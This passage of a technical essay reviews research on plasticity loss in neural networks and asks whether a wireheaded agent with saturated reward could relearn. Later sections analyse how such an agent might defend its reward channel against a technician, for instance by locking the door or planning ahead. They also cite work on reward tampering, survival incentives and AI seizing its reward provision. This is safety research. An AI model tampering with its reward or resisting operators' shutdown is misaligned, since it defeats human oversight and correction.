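The second set comes from *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, which varies how smoothly one task turns into the next. In one experiment, a four-layer network memorized successive sets of random labels for 5,120 handwritten digits. Each set replaced the last either at once or in stages, with each stage covering 50%, 10%, 5% or 2% of the transition. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 tasks when the labels changed at once, but stayed nearly perfect throughout when they changed in 2% stages. The smoother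 transitions also left fewer dormant units and a less sharply curved loss.

A small language model trained on one letter code after another showed the same pattern, with a sharp drop after about 12 tasks when the code changed abruptly. In the paper's main test on digits, though, networks with gradual transitions still lost a little plasticity after about 35 tasks.

To move from old labels to new ones, the researchers first faded the old labels until all ten digits were equally likely for every image, then faded in the new labels. Halfway through, the target was constant across all inputs. In the version with two stages of 50%, the network trained on this constant target and then went straight to the new labels. It lost less plasticity than a network that switched directly from the old labels to the new.

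Training on a constant target evidently does not necessarily ruin a network. But the training here was much shorter than in the opening case. The classifier also did not have to maintain a high output, because it can make all digits equally likely by setting its outputs to zero.

The paper explains its results through the shape of the loss. It proves that if each small change moves the nearby minimum only slightly, gradient descent can follow the minimum from task to task. The proof assumes that each new loss is a slightly distorted copy of the old one. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used Adam. Smaller changes also produce smaller jumps in the gradient, so Adam's running averages could explain part of the result.

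This evidence suggests that an agent with bootstrapped targets should cope fairly well with a lost reward, because its targets fall by only about 1% per round. But if the agent rarely refreshes its target network, the main network may fit each new target quickly and then have almost no error until the next refresh. Over 5,000 steps with almost no error, √v falls to about 8% of its earlier value, so the next refresh can again cause oversized updates. The agent would then experience hundreds of small shocks instead of one large one. An agent whose target network follows the main network continuously would avoid most of them.

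### Which agents would be damaged by the fall

The damage may therefore happen when the reward falls rather than during the long constant period before it. This is possible only if the agent is still training. An agent with frozen weights would receive no updates after the fall, so it could neither lose plasticity nor learn.

The agent's gradients must also have been close to zero for thousands of steps. A slightly unsteady reward would prevent this, because it causes small errors that keep v from decaying to near zero. A second prediction task, such as predicting camera images, would also produce regular gradients in the layers that both tasks share. Only the weights used solely for the value estimate would then be exposed to the full effect.

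An agent would be most vulnerable if it used Adam with its usual settings, ReLU units, and a target that drops all the way at once, either because the episode ends or because the agent learns from full sums of rewards. An agent that uses a large ε and bootstraps from a slowly moving target network would be much less vulnerable. Plain gradient descent has no outdated average to inflate its steps, but they are proportional to the error, so an error of −100 could still cause very large ones.

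A plasticity test made before the reward falls could miss the danger. In their experiments on the bandit agent, Lyle and colleagues gave each saved copy a fresh optimizer before training it on the probe task. This is a good way to measure the condition of the weights, but it removes the outdated averages that the agent's own optimizer would still hold when the reward fell. An experiment on saturated rewards would therefore need to test each saved copy twice, once with a fresh optimizer and once with the agent's own. If a copy learned poorly only with the agent's own optimizer, the weights could still learn after the constant reward, and the first updates afterwards did the damage.

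## Do network size, architecture and training method prevent or reverse the loss?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained with few safeguards. Larger networks usually keep their plasticity for longer, and several common design choices slow the loss or prevent it for as long as researchers have tested them. Other methods restore lost plasticity, often by erasing some of what the network has learned. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for networks whose targets keep changing, and some would work differently under a constant reward.

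### Larger networks lose plasticity later

Early experiments on image tasks suggested that larger networks are less prone to plasticity loss. Dohare and colleagues found that the loss began sooner in smaller networks, and Lyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger ones were more robust. But when Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of every layer in a DQN reinforcement learning agent, its scores improved slightly at most, and about the same share of its neurons became dormant.

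In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested the effect of size by training eight GPT-style language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts text into numbers. Each model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, one after another. Each task was 5 billion tokens in one language, and after Russian the cycle began again with new text.

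At the end of each cycle, they copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not part of the cycle. They measured the area under the copy's error curve during this training, where a smaller area means faster learning, and then discarded the copy.

At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. The area shrank by 0.5% for the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% for the largest. Eventually the area began to grow again in every model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues smoothed each curve and took its lowest point as the onset of plasticity loss.

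| Parameters (millions) | Onset (tasks) | Onset (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 |

The largest model has about 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its onset came only about 20 times later. The fitted curve is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

where T is the onset in tasks and P the number of parameters. By this formula, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters would reach it after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. These figures extrapolate well beyond the largest model in the study, and the fit is loose even within its range. For the 53-million-parameter model, the formula gives an onset of 32 tasks instead of 54.

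The onset is also milder than plasticity loss as Klein and colleagues define it. It marks when a model starts to learn Vietnamese more slowly than it did at its best, and the model might still learn faster than a fresh network. The decline is so small that differences between the training languages often hid it. For the smallest model, the area was 1.7% larger after training on Russian than after English. To reduce this noise, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues based the final estimates only on tests made after Chinese, German and Russian.

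Another experiment is closer to the opening case because the training data did not change over time. The three smallest models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, and all eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell behind its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. The decline therefore does not require abrupt changes of task. But the target in text changes at almost every position, so even a steady mixture is far from a constant target.

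A larger network might not help in the same way under a saturated reward. In the earlier example with 512 features, the output bias supplied only about 0.2% of a rise in the predictions. With 4,096 features, it would supply about 0.02%. A wider network therefore depends even more on its features to produce a high average value. No one seems to have tested whether the extra features make up for this.

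### What the main preventives act on

Lyle and colleagues (2024) argue that plasticity loss has several independent mechanisms, so a method that blocks one may not block the others. Layer normalization, weight decay and categorical outputs each act mainly on a different mechanism.

For each input, layer normalization takes the weighted sum going into each unit, subtracts the layer's average sum, and divides by the layer's standard deviation. Suppose four ReLU units have sums of 3, 1, −1 and −3 in some state, so the first two are active. If training lowers all four sums by 5, all four units become inactive in a layer without normalization. With layer normalization, the average also falls by 5, so the normalized values stay at about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, and the first two units remain active.

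Layer normalization protects a network from the kind of shared downward push that killed units after a sudden change of labels. A unit can still die if its sum falls relative to the others for every input. Even then, its sum affects the layer's average and standard deviation, so some gradient reaches its incoming weights. According to Klein and colleagues, this gradient can revive dead ReLU units.

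Layer normalization is less effective against a high average target. In the experiments with target offsets, it reduced but did not eliminate the damage, particularly when the new targets had no offset.

Weight decay limits the growth of the weights. Larger weights tend to go with a more sharply curved loss, which makes training less stable. In networks with layer normalization, they also slow learning. Doubling all the weights into a layer doesn't change its normalized values, but an update of the same size then changes the weights by half as much relative to their size. Lyle and colleagues found that such networks got steadily worse at new tasks as their weights grew. This is one reason layer normalization and weight decay work well together.

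Categorical outputs let a network predict targets with a high average without using very large features. The network outputs probabilities for a set of fixed values rather than a single number, and its estimate is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. The two-hot encoding splits each target between the two nearest fixed values. If these are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, a target of 97 becomes a probability of 0.7 on 100 and 0.3 on 90.

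On the bandit task with a discount factor of 0.99, the two-hot encoding appeared to remove the problem. It failed when the discount factor was 0, which Lyle and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. The network had put almost all its probability on single values, so its error jumped when the targets changed. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of each target's probability evenly over all the fixed values, reduced this problem.

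A saturated reward could cause the same overconfidence. If one of the fixed values is exactly 100, the network should put all the probability on it in every state, and training keeps pushing the network closer to certainty. Klein and colleagues note that the fixed values usually range from −10 to 10. An agent with that range could never predict 100. Its predictions would reach the ceiling of 10 after about 11 rounds of bootstrapped targets, so they would rise for a much shorter time.

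### How well the combination works

Lyle and colleagues tested layer normalization together with an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss and shrinks them much as weight decay does. They trained three kinds of network on 20 successive photograph tasks of 75,000 steps each. Accuracy tended to rise from one task to the next. They also tried a penalty on large gradients, an optimizer that takes curvature into account, and InFeR, but none consistently did better than layer normalization with the L2 penalty.

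The L2 penalty interfered with learning in Atari agents, so Lyle and colleagues paired layer normalization with categorical outputs instead. Adding layer normalization to two agents that already had categorical outputs modestly raised their average scores over 57 games. Layer normalization also helped SAC agents on almost all the simulated robot tasks, with an especially large gain for the humanoid robot.

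The language models became slower to learn despite having both layer normalization and weight decay. This may be compatible with the image classifier results, because a slowdown of about 1% would be hard to see in the classifiers' accuracy over 20 tasks. It would also matter little to an agent that had thousands of steps to relearn.

Klein and colleagues conclude that general methods of this kind tend to do better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. They advise starting with layer normalization and spectral normalization, which divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. If these are not enough, they suggest soft resets, which mix the current weights with fresh random ones.

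They also report exceptions. Layer normalization greatly improved agents that controlled a simulated dog but harmed agents on MetaWorld, a collection of robot-arm tasks. Categorical outputs did worse than ordinary ones in the Atari games Phoenix and Alien. Researchers cannot yet predict which method will suit a given environment, so the advice is a starting point for trial and error.

### Preventives when there is nothing to learn

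Weight decay helps when targets keep changing because the gradients keep rebuilding the weights that matter. Under a constant reward, it can shrink unused weights to almost nothing, and this could happen quickly. The largest language model in the study used a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. In the usual form of its optimizer, these settings multiply each weight by 0.9999 at every step. A weight with no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps, less than the length of one of the study's 9,537-step tasks.

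A small L2 penalty can also erase an unused weight quickly under Adam. With the penalty of 10⁻⁵ that Lyle and colleagues used and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need about 35 million steps to halve the weight. Adam would need about 6,000 if the weight's earlier gradients were around 0.001, because it takes much larger steps relative to the gradient once its running averages have faded.

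These results are calculated, not measured. The closest support is in *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026), which notes that weight penalties sometimes worsen the loss of feature rank because they pull weights towards zero. *AltNet* was describing agents that still had something to learn, and the effect could be stronger in an agent with nothing to learn.

Layer normalization would hide some of this damage. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shrinkage shared by all the weights into a layer, so the features could keep their normal size and variety for a long time. But the tiny weights behind them would be easy to overwrite. If decay had reduced a typical weight from 0.05 to 0.00005, Adam's first step after a long quiet period, about 0.003, would be 60 times the weight's size. The first few updates after the reward fell could replace the old features almost entirely.

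L2 Init, a variant of L2 regularization, pulls each weight towards its initial value instead of towards zero, because networks are known to learn quickly from their initial weights. During a long constant reward, the unused weights would drift back to those values. The agent would lose its old skills but might recover a fresh network's ability to learn without a reset.

### Replacing individual neurons

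Methods that restore plasticity replace weights with fresh random ones, and they differ mainly in how much of the network they replace. The most selective is ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", which Sokar and colleagues designed. It works as follows:

1. Train the agent as usual for a fixed number of steps.
2. Compute the dormancy score of every hidden neuron.
3. Select the neurons that score at or below a threshold, usually 0.1.
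4. Give these neurons new random incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
5. Set their outgoing weights to zero and resume training.

ReDo gives a neuron new incoming weights so that it responds to its inputs again. It also sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so the neuron has no effect on the network's output until further training changes them. Removing the old outgoing weights barely changes the agent's behaviour, because the neuron was contributing almost nothing.

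Sokar and colleagues compared ReDo with periodic resets and weight decay in DQN agents trained on 17 Atari games with four times the usual number of gradient steps. The agents with ReDo scored highest. Performance collapsed when they recycled random neurons or the most active ones instead of dormant ones.

If the agent kept training with ReDo while its reward was constant, recycled neurons would stay active but unused, and would be available to help correct an error when one appeared. But a high average value could distort the dormancy score, which compares each neuron's activation with its layer's mean. Suppose 10 of a layer's 100 neurons represent a value of 100 and have an average activation of 100, while the other 90 average 1. The layer's mean is then 10.9, and each of the 90 scores about 0.09. ReDo would recycle all 90, although they might be the neurons that still distinguish one state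 from another.

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which replaces neurons in the same way but selects them differently. As Klein and colleagues describe it, the algorithm updates a measure of each neuron's usefulness after every gradient step, based on the neuron's activation and the size of its weights. It then replaces a small percentage of the least useful neurons in each layer, clears the optimizer's running averages for them, and protects new neurons from being replaced too soon. Tracking every neuron takes extra computation and memory.

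Continual backpropagation always replaces the least useful neurons, so it would keep replacing them during a constant reward. If a network needs only its output bias to predict 100, all of its neurons contribute little, and the algorithm could gradually replace every one. The network would still be able to learn, but it would lose the features that supported its old skills.

### Adding a new head or starting again

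Plasticity injection adds a fresh output section, or head, without changing the agent's current predictions. According to Klein and colleagues, it replaces the old value estimate with

Q(s) = h(s; θ) + h(s; θ₁) − h(s; θ₂),

where s is the state and h is the head. The old weights θ are frozen. The weights θ₁ are new and random, and they can learn. The weights θ₂ are a frozen copy of θ₁ as it was at the start, so at first the last two terms cancel. For example, if the old head predicts 100 and both new ones output 3, the total is still 100. To bring the prediction down to 60, the trainable head has to learn to output −37.

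Adding a new head keeps everything the old network had learned but makes the network larger. It helps most when the damage is in the last layers, where researchers have mostly found it. If the layers below produce identical features for every state, the new head cannot tell states apart until those layers change.

A full reset replaces the whole network, which removes every fault in the weights along with everything the network has learned. The agent's performance drops sharply until it has relearned from its replay buffer. Soft resets are gentler, computing each new weight as

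new weight = α · old weight + (1 − α) · random weight.

Some Atari agents use an α of about 0.8 for their early layers, which keeps about 80% of each old weight at a soft reset, and reset the later layers completely. Training between resets normally repairs the damage to what the network has learned. Under a constant reward, nothing would drive the repair of features that the prediction doesn't need, and after ten soft resets only about 11% of an old weight would remain.

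AltNet, proposed by Maheshwari and colleagues, avoids the drop in performance after a full reset by keeping two networks. One acts while the other only learns, using the acting network's experience and a shared replay buffer. At regular intervals the two swap roles, and the network that had been acting is reset. A reset network therefore has time to train before it acts again. An earlier method with several networks also reset them one at a time, but it let a newly reset network influence the agent's actions, so performance still fell after each reset.

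Maheshwari and colleagues tested AltNet with SAC on four simulated robot tasks, at two replay ratios. AltNet had the highest average score over training in seven of the eight combinations of task and replay ratio. It beat ordinary SAC by about 38%, SAC with standard resets by 12%, and the earlier multi-network method by 6%. Halving the size of both networks made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from having more parameters.

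The replay buffer was important to this success. When Maheshwari and colleagues cut its capacity from a million steps to 400,000, performance fell noticeably. In one task, they also stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, when most of the learning was over, and performance declined. But AltNet also helped a PPO agent, which has no replay buffer. It scored nearly twice as high as ordinary PPO on a walking task with a simulated ant, because the resting network could learn from the acting network's latest experience.

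| Method | What it replaces | What the agent keeps | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDo | Dormant neurons | Nearly all its behaviour | Misses problems in active neurons |
| Continual backpropagation | The least useful neurons | Features it still uses | Extra computation at every step |
| Plasticity injection | Adds a new head | All its current predictions | A larger network, with old lower layers |
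| Soft reset | Part of every weight | Some of its knowledge | Needs a well-chosen mixture |
| Full reset | The whole network | Its replay buffer, if it has one | Performance drops until it relearns |
| AltNet | Each of two networks in turn | A trained network in control | A second network and a large buffer |

### What a restored agent could relearn

Restoring plasticity after a long saturated reward would not bring back lost skills. A reset agent normally relearns from its replay buffer, but a wireheaded agent's buffer eventually contains only rewards of 1. A reset network can learn from that buffer that every state is worth 100, but not how to earn a reward. AltNet would have the same problem. In its tests with one gradient step per environment step, it reset each network every 200,000 steps and used a buffer of a million transitions. After a million steps of constant reward, the last ordinary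 reward would leave the buffer. Within another 200,000 steps, both networks would have been reset and would have trained only on constant reward since.

The agent could still learn from new experience once its reward fell, if some of its actions restored the reward. A fresh network would have to find those actions by exploring, without the agent's old skills. If an operator wanted the agent to relearn quickly, plasticity injection or ReDo might be a better choice, because both keep more of the old network.

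Whether the agent in the opening case could relearn therefore depends partly on choices its designers probably made for other reasons. They might have added layer normalization to stabilize training, or chosen a discount factor to make the agent plan further ahead. Each choice also affects how much plasticity the agent keeps under a constant reward. Plasticity loss need not be permanent, since anyone who controls the training process can reset neurons or add a new head.

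An operator could check for plasticity loss before the reward fell. Klein and colleagues point out that plasticity injection can diagnose the loss, because a large improvement after the injection shows that lost plasticity had been holding the agent back. The operator could make two copies of the wireheaded agent, inject a new head into one, and train both on the same new task. If only the copy with the new head learned well, the original had probably lost the ability to relearn on its own.

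## How could an agent respond to a threatened reward channel without retraining?

An agent could respond without changing its weights by following a habit already in its policy, planning with a model of the world, or adapting to what it has just observed. It can start any of these while the reward is still at its maximum. Learning through weight changes usually can't start until the reward falls, because a threat alone gives the network no error to correct. An agent that has lost its plasticity might therefore still defend its reward channel, if the long constant reward has not also damaged the abilities it would use.

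### A threat is not yet a loss

Suppose a technician announces on Monday that she will cut the reward channel on Friday. Until then, the agent keeps receiving a reward of 1. If its value network predicts 100 in every state, including states where the technician is nearby with her tools, the bootstrapped target is also 100. The error is therefore zero, and even a network with perfect plasticity would not update.

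Training can even remove a useful warning. Suppose the unfamiliar sight of the technician happens to lower the network's prediction to 90 for as long as she is there. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, slightly above the prediction, so every uneventful step before the cut moves the prediction back towards 100.

A threat does produce an error if the network has already learned what tends to follow it. Suppose that, early in the agent's training, half of the technician's visits ended the episode one step later. The correct value of a state with the technician in it was then 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 100 = 50.5. Each time she appeared, the target for the preceding state was about 51 instead of 100, so the network had a large error before the agent had lost any reward. But the network would keep its low estimate for states with the technician only if she rarely came during the long constant period,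 because uneventful visits would raise that estimate back toward 100.

An agent that must relearn can start only after the reward has fallen, and only if it is still training and can still act. If the training program waits for a reward reading that never arrives, the weights don't change. If a technician has cut the power to a robot's motors, the robot can't use anything it learns. Relearning may also be slow, because the first error after the drop may be only −1.

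### Habits already in the policy

Before its reward saturated, an agent may have learned to protect its reward channel. For example, if people interrupted it several times while it was gaining control, it may have learned to lock the door whenever someone approached. The sight of the technician would then trigger the same action without further learning.

How well such a habit lasts depends on where the agent stores it. A DQN agent stores it in the difference between its value estimates for two actions, such as 100 for locking the door and 60 for ignoring the visitor. If visitors keep coming during the constant period and the reward stays at 1 whatever the agent does, both estimates approach 100, and the agent has no reason to prefer locking the door. If nobody comes, the difference can change only as a side effect of training on other states.

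REINFORCE and SAC agents store the habit in a separate policy network. A constant reward stops REINFORCE's updates, so the habit can remain. SAC's updates keep favouring varied behaviour, which would gradually make the choice of action random.

A test of plasticity would not detect this kind of forgetting. A habit also works only in situations like those in which the agent learned it. For example, locking the door does not stop a technician who can cut the channel from another building.

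### Planning with a learned model

An agent that plans could respond to a threat it has never encountered. The forum essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns to predict the effects of its actions, the reward at each step, and the long-term reward that follows. It then takes the actions with the highest predicted future reward. It cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical events, so it estimates their reward from the rewards it has received.

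Suppose the agent predicts that the technician will cut the channel after three more rewarded steps. Doing nothing is then worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, while locking the door preserves a value of about 100. The agent locks the door, although its reward has not fallen and its weights have not changed.

This works only if the agent predicts a reward of 0 after the cut. Its reward model, the part that predicts the reward at each step, has also trained on a constant target for a long time. If the reward model has come to predict 1 in every situation, the agent will value both plans at 100, even if it foresees the cut cable in detail.

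Whether that happens depends on what the reward model had learned before the constant period. According to the essay, updates stop once the agent predicts its rewards accurately, so it tends to keep the first method that predicts them well. A model that already linked the reward to an intact cable would make no errors during the constant period and could keep that link. A model that had instead linked the reward to doing the intended task would make errors as soon as the agent received full reward without working. Training might correct these errors by raising the predicted reward everywhere. An agent that planned its takeover of the channel is more likely to have the first kind of model than one that found the takeover by trial and error.

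According to the essay, a planning agent also might not want to protect its reward. Such an agent pursues whatever its value function rates highly, which may be something that used to accompany reward and not the reward signal itself. The essay therefore leaves open whether a robot controlled by a reward button would try to seize the button. The agent in the opening case has already taken control of its channel, which makes an interest in the channel more likely but doesn't prove it.

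Planning also lets an agent start relearning before it loses any reward. According to the essay, an agent can imagine a sequence of events, find that its value function and reward model disagree, and update one to match the other. If the reward model predicts 0 after a cut but the value network still predicts 100, the imagined target is 99, so the network has an error of −1 before anyone cuts the cable. This also depends on plasticity, because the network has to learn from the imagined experience.

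Some algorithms already train mainly on imagined experience. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) trains a SAC agent on data from a learned world model, with at least 20 updates for each real step. An MBPO agent could in principle practise defending its reward channel before the technician arrived, but only if its world model predicted her actions well.

World models can also have a primacy bias. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, varied how often MBPO updated its world model and its agent while learning to control a simulated hopping robot. Doubling the default rate of one world-model update every 250 steps made little difference, but performance fell significantly at five and ten times the default. In contrast, performance improved as the agent was updated more often, up to 80 times per step.

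Resetting the agent's networks made MBPO worse. In tests with frequent world-model updates, resetting the last two hidden layers of the world model improved performance on three of four robot tasks. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the agent overfits less because it trains on plentiful, slightly noisy generated data, while the world model trains only on the smaller supply of real experience.

These experiments used varying rewards, so they don't show what a saturated reward would do. But they suggest that if an agent spends a long time in one unchanging room, its world model might fit that room so closely that it predicts poorly when someone walks in with a ladder.

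### Adapting within the context

In-context adaptation is a change of behaviour driven by what the agent has observed or remembered, with its weights unchanged. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy of such an agent as

π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ), with θ fixed.

Here aₜ is the action, oₜ the current observation and θ the weights. Cₜ is the context, which may contain earlier observations, actions and rewards, retrieved memories, or written instructions. The same weights can produce a different action when the context changes.

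A network can acquire this ability by training on many tasks. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, provided one of the founding demonstrations, using a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. Training works as follows:

1. Choose a task at random from a large family, without telling the network which one it is.
2. Let the network play several episodes of the task. At each step, give it the new observation along with its last action and reward.
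3. Keep the hidden state from one episode to the next, and clear it only when a new task begins.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

No fixed behaviour does well on every task, so training favours weights that let the network identify its task from early rewards. Training also favours exploration, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, because early discoveries can raise later rewards. After training, the weights can stay fixed while the hidden state changes with each new observation and reward.

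Duan and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. They also tested it on random worlds with ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. The table shows total rewards, including those of the best hand-designed method in each case.

| Problem | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
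|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 choices | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 choices | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random worlds, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random worlds, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² matched or beat the other methods when it had little time and fell behind when it had more. In the 50-arm problem, the same network design performed as well as the best method when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy that method's choices, so the design was not the limit. An agent whose reward had just fallen would benefit most from the fast early learning, as long as the new situation resembled its training tasks.

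Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also learn this way. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trained one to predict the actions in records of other agents learning their tasks. The transformer could then improve its behaviour on a task without changing its weights.

More recently, *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) tested whether a transformer could estimate values in this way. Its average error over 300 randomly generated tasks with different rewards and dynamics fell as the context grew, with its weights fixed. A value estimate can therefore change without a gradient step. But the transformer did not choose actions, so the result doesn't show that an agent could find a way to restore its reward.

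A long constant reward can make these agents slow to react when the reward changes. As Run and Ding explain, old context can mislead an agent after its environment changes. Suppose the context holds 10,000 steps, all with a reward of 1, and the reward then falls to 0. After 100 steps without reward, the average over the context is still 0.99. An agent that relied on this average would barely react, while one that gave more weight to the last ten steps would react almost at once.

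RL² training does little to teach a network the second approach, because each task stays the same until the hidden state is cleared. Run and Ding point out that good results on unfamiliar tasks don't show that an agent can recover from a change partway through, and they recommend measuring that recovery directly. Training on tasks whose rewards sometimes change without warning would be more relevant preparation for losing a reward channel.

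An agent can also begin adapting in context before it loses any reward. If the agent is built on a language model and the technician's announcement is in its context, it may already know enough about cables and technicians to understand what will happen on Friday, without needing an example of a lost reward.

Reading the announcement may not change the agent's behaviour, though. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) argues that when a language model's context lists its past attempts and the rewards they received, what the model does is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. If such a model mainly imitates its context, thousands of idle steps with full reward would encourage it to stay idle.

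### Shared and separate features

If the agent's weights were frozen before the reward became constant, the constant reward cannot damage the weights behind any of these responses. The agent would keep its habits, world model and ability to use context, and only the contents of its memory would change. If training continues, the risk of damage depends on whether the value estimate shares features with the rest of the agent.

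Suppose one network supplies features to the value estimate, the planner and the memory. If training on the constant target makes those features alike in every state, the planner can no longer distinguish an open door from a locked one, and the memory would record much the same thing whatever happened. Even an RL² network whose features stayed distinct could lose its ability to adapt. It learned to use its memory only because doing so earned more reward. Once every action earns a reward of 1, using the memory brings no advantage, so training no longer maintains the ability, and weight decay could gradually erase it.

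MBPO is closer to the opposite case. Its world model consists of seven networks, separate from the agent's, that learn to predict what happens in the environment. A constant value target sends no gradient into them, and they still receive useful errors as long as something happens that they did not predict.

Many designs fall between the two, with shared features that are also trained on a varied prediction task. Such a task should help keep the features distinct, as predicting random rewards did for Atari agents that rarely scored. But it preserves only the distinctions that are useful for its predictions. Features trained to predict the next camera image might record the position of every chair and omit a small warning light on the reward channel. In a very predictable environment, the prediction errors would eventually shrink too. No published experiment seems to have compared shared and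 separate features after long training on a saturated reward.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adaptation through context with adaptation through weight updates in language model agents. Its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use the experience they retain. Even with separate features, an agent that had lost its plasticity could have trouble improving in this way, though it could still use its memory as well as before.

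Researchers could test whether an agent's response to a threatened reward channel depended on changes to its weights. They would threaten the channel, let the agent respond, and then restore its weights from before the threat while leaving its memory intact. If the agent still defended the channel, it would not have needed the weight changes to do so. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes this check for robots that update their weights during use.

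## Would an agent that cannot relearn be safer, or only brittle?

Here, an agent is safer if it is less likely to act harmfully to keep its reward, and brittle if its behaviour breaks down when conditions change. An agent can be both. Losing plasticity would make most agents more brittle, but it would make an agent safer only if defending the reward channel requires new learning. It could also make the agent harder to correct.

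### Would the agent have a reason to resist?

If a wireheaded agent had no reason to protect its reward, its plasticity would hardly matter. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this question with idealized agents that weigh up every environment a computer could simulate and choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations, including its reward. The reinforcement learning agent sets the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. It does so at the latest when it assigns the box's existence a probability above

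1/(2 − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

As long as nothing can change the agent's code, it loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the code. In their simplest case, this turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives a reward of 0. The agent gets its full reward exactly as long as its original code survives, so the best way to maximize reward is also the best way to survive. This suggests that the same wireheaded agent could be idle before a threat appears and protective afterward.

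The result applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment and does not learn. In this model, then, the agent can protect itself without learning anything new. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from an agent that has to learn, but they don't prove it.

They also describe a kind of brittleness that doesn't involve damaged networks. Suppose an agent values only its survival, and whenever it takes a certain action, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never takes the action again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless.

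In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. This definition does not depend on whether training would ever lead the agent to act that way. By inference, an agent that had lost its plasticity would still have a goal of protecting its reward channel, but might never act on it. Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove the goal, so that the agent has no reason to tamper however capable it becomes, whereas losing plasticity would remove only one means of pursuing the goal.

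Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the incentive can arise from how an agent learns its goal. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take over sending the reward. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

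None of these arguments, including the idle view, seems to have plasticity as a premise. The argument that losing plasticity makes an agent safer therefore has to be judged separately.

### The case for safety

Suppose the agent does have a reason to protect its reward. If it cannot learn, it must rely on what it can already do when the technician arrives. Operators could study a copy for as long as they liked, list its defences, and choose a way to cut the reward channel that those defences would not prevent.

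If the agent could still learn, such a plan could go out of date while the operators were carrying it out. Whenever a failed attempt briefly lowered the reward, the agent would learn which of its actions had restored it.

The argument also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the agent's goals, which operators may never know for certain. If an agent cannot learn a new defence, that is true whatever its goals are.

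### Models that are deliberately hard to retrain

Some researchers have tried to make networks hard to train, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further, for purposes its developers wanted to rule out. They want a model that does its intended work well but resists fine-tuning for specific harmful tasks.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, define success in terms close to the definition of plasticity loss. They compare how well the published model does a harmful task after fine-tuning with how well a randomly initialized network does it after training on the same data. If the difference is zero or negative, the attacker gains nothing by starting from the published model. Their training method repeats four steps:

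1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy does the task.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that fine-tuned copies will do worse.
4. In the same adjustment, keep the original model good at its intended task.

The experiment used a very small language model that read professional biographies. The model's intended task was to identify each person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. The blocked model learned to identify gender about as well as a randomly initialized network did, and it still identified professions well.

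Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, slow learning through the curvature of the loss, as spectral collapse does by accident. The condition number κ of the Hessian is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, after t steps of gradient descent, the squared distance between the current weights and the best ones is at most

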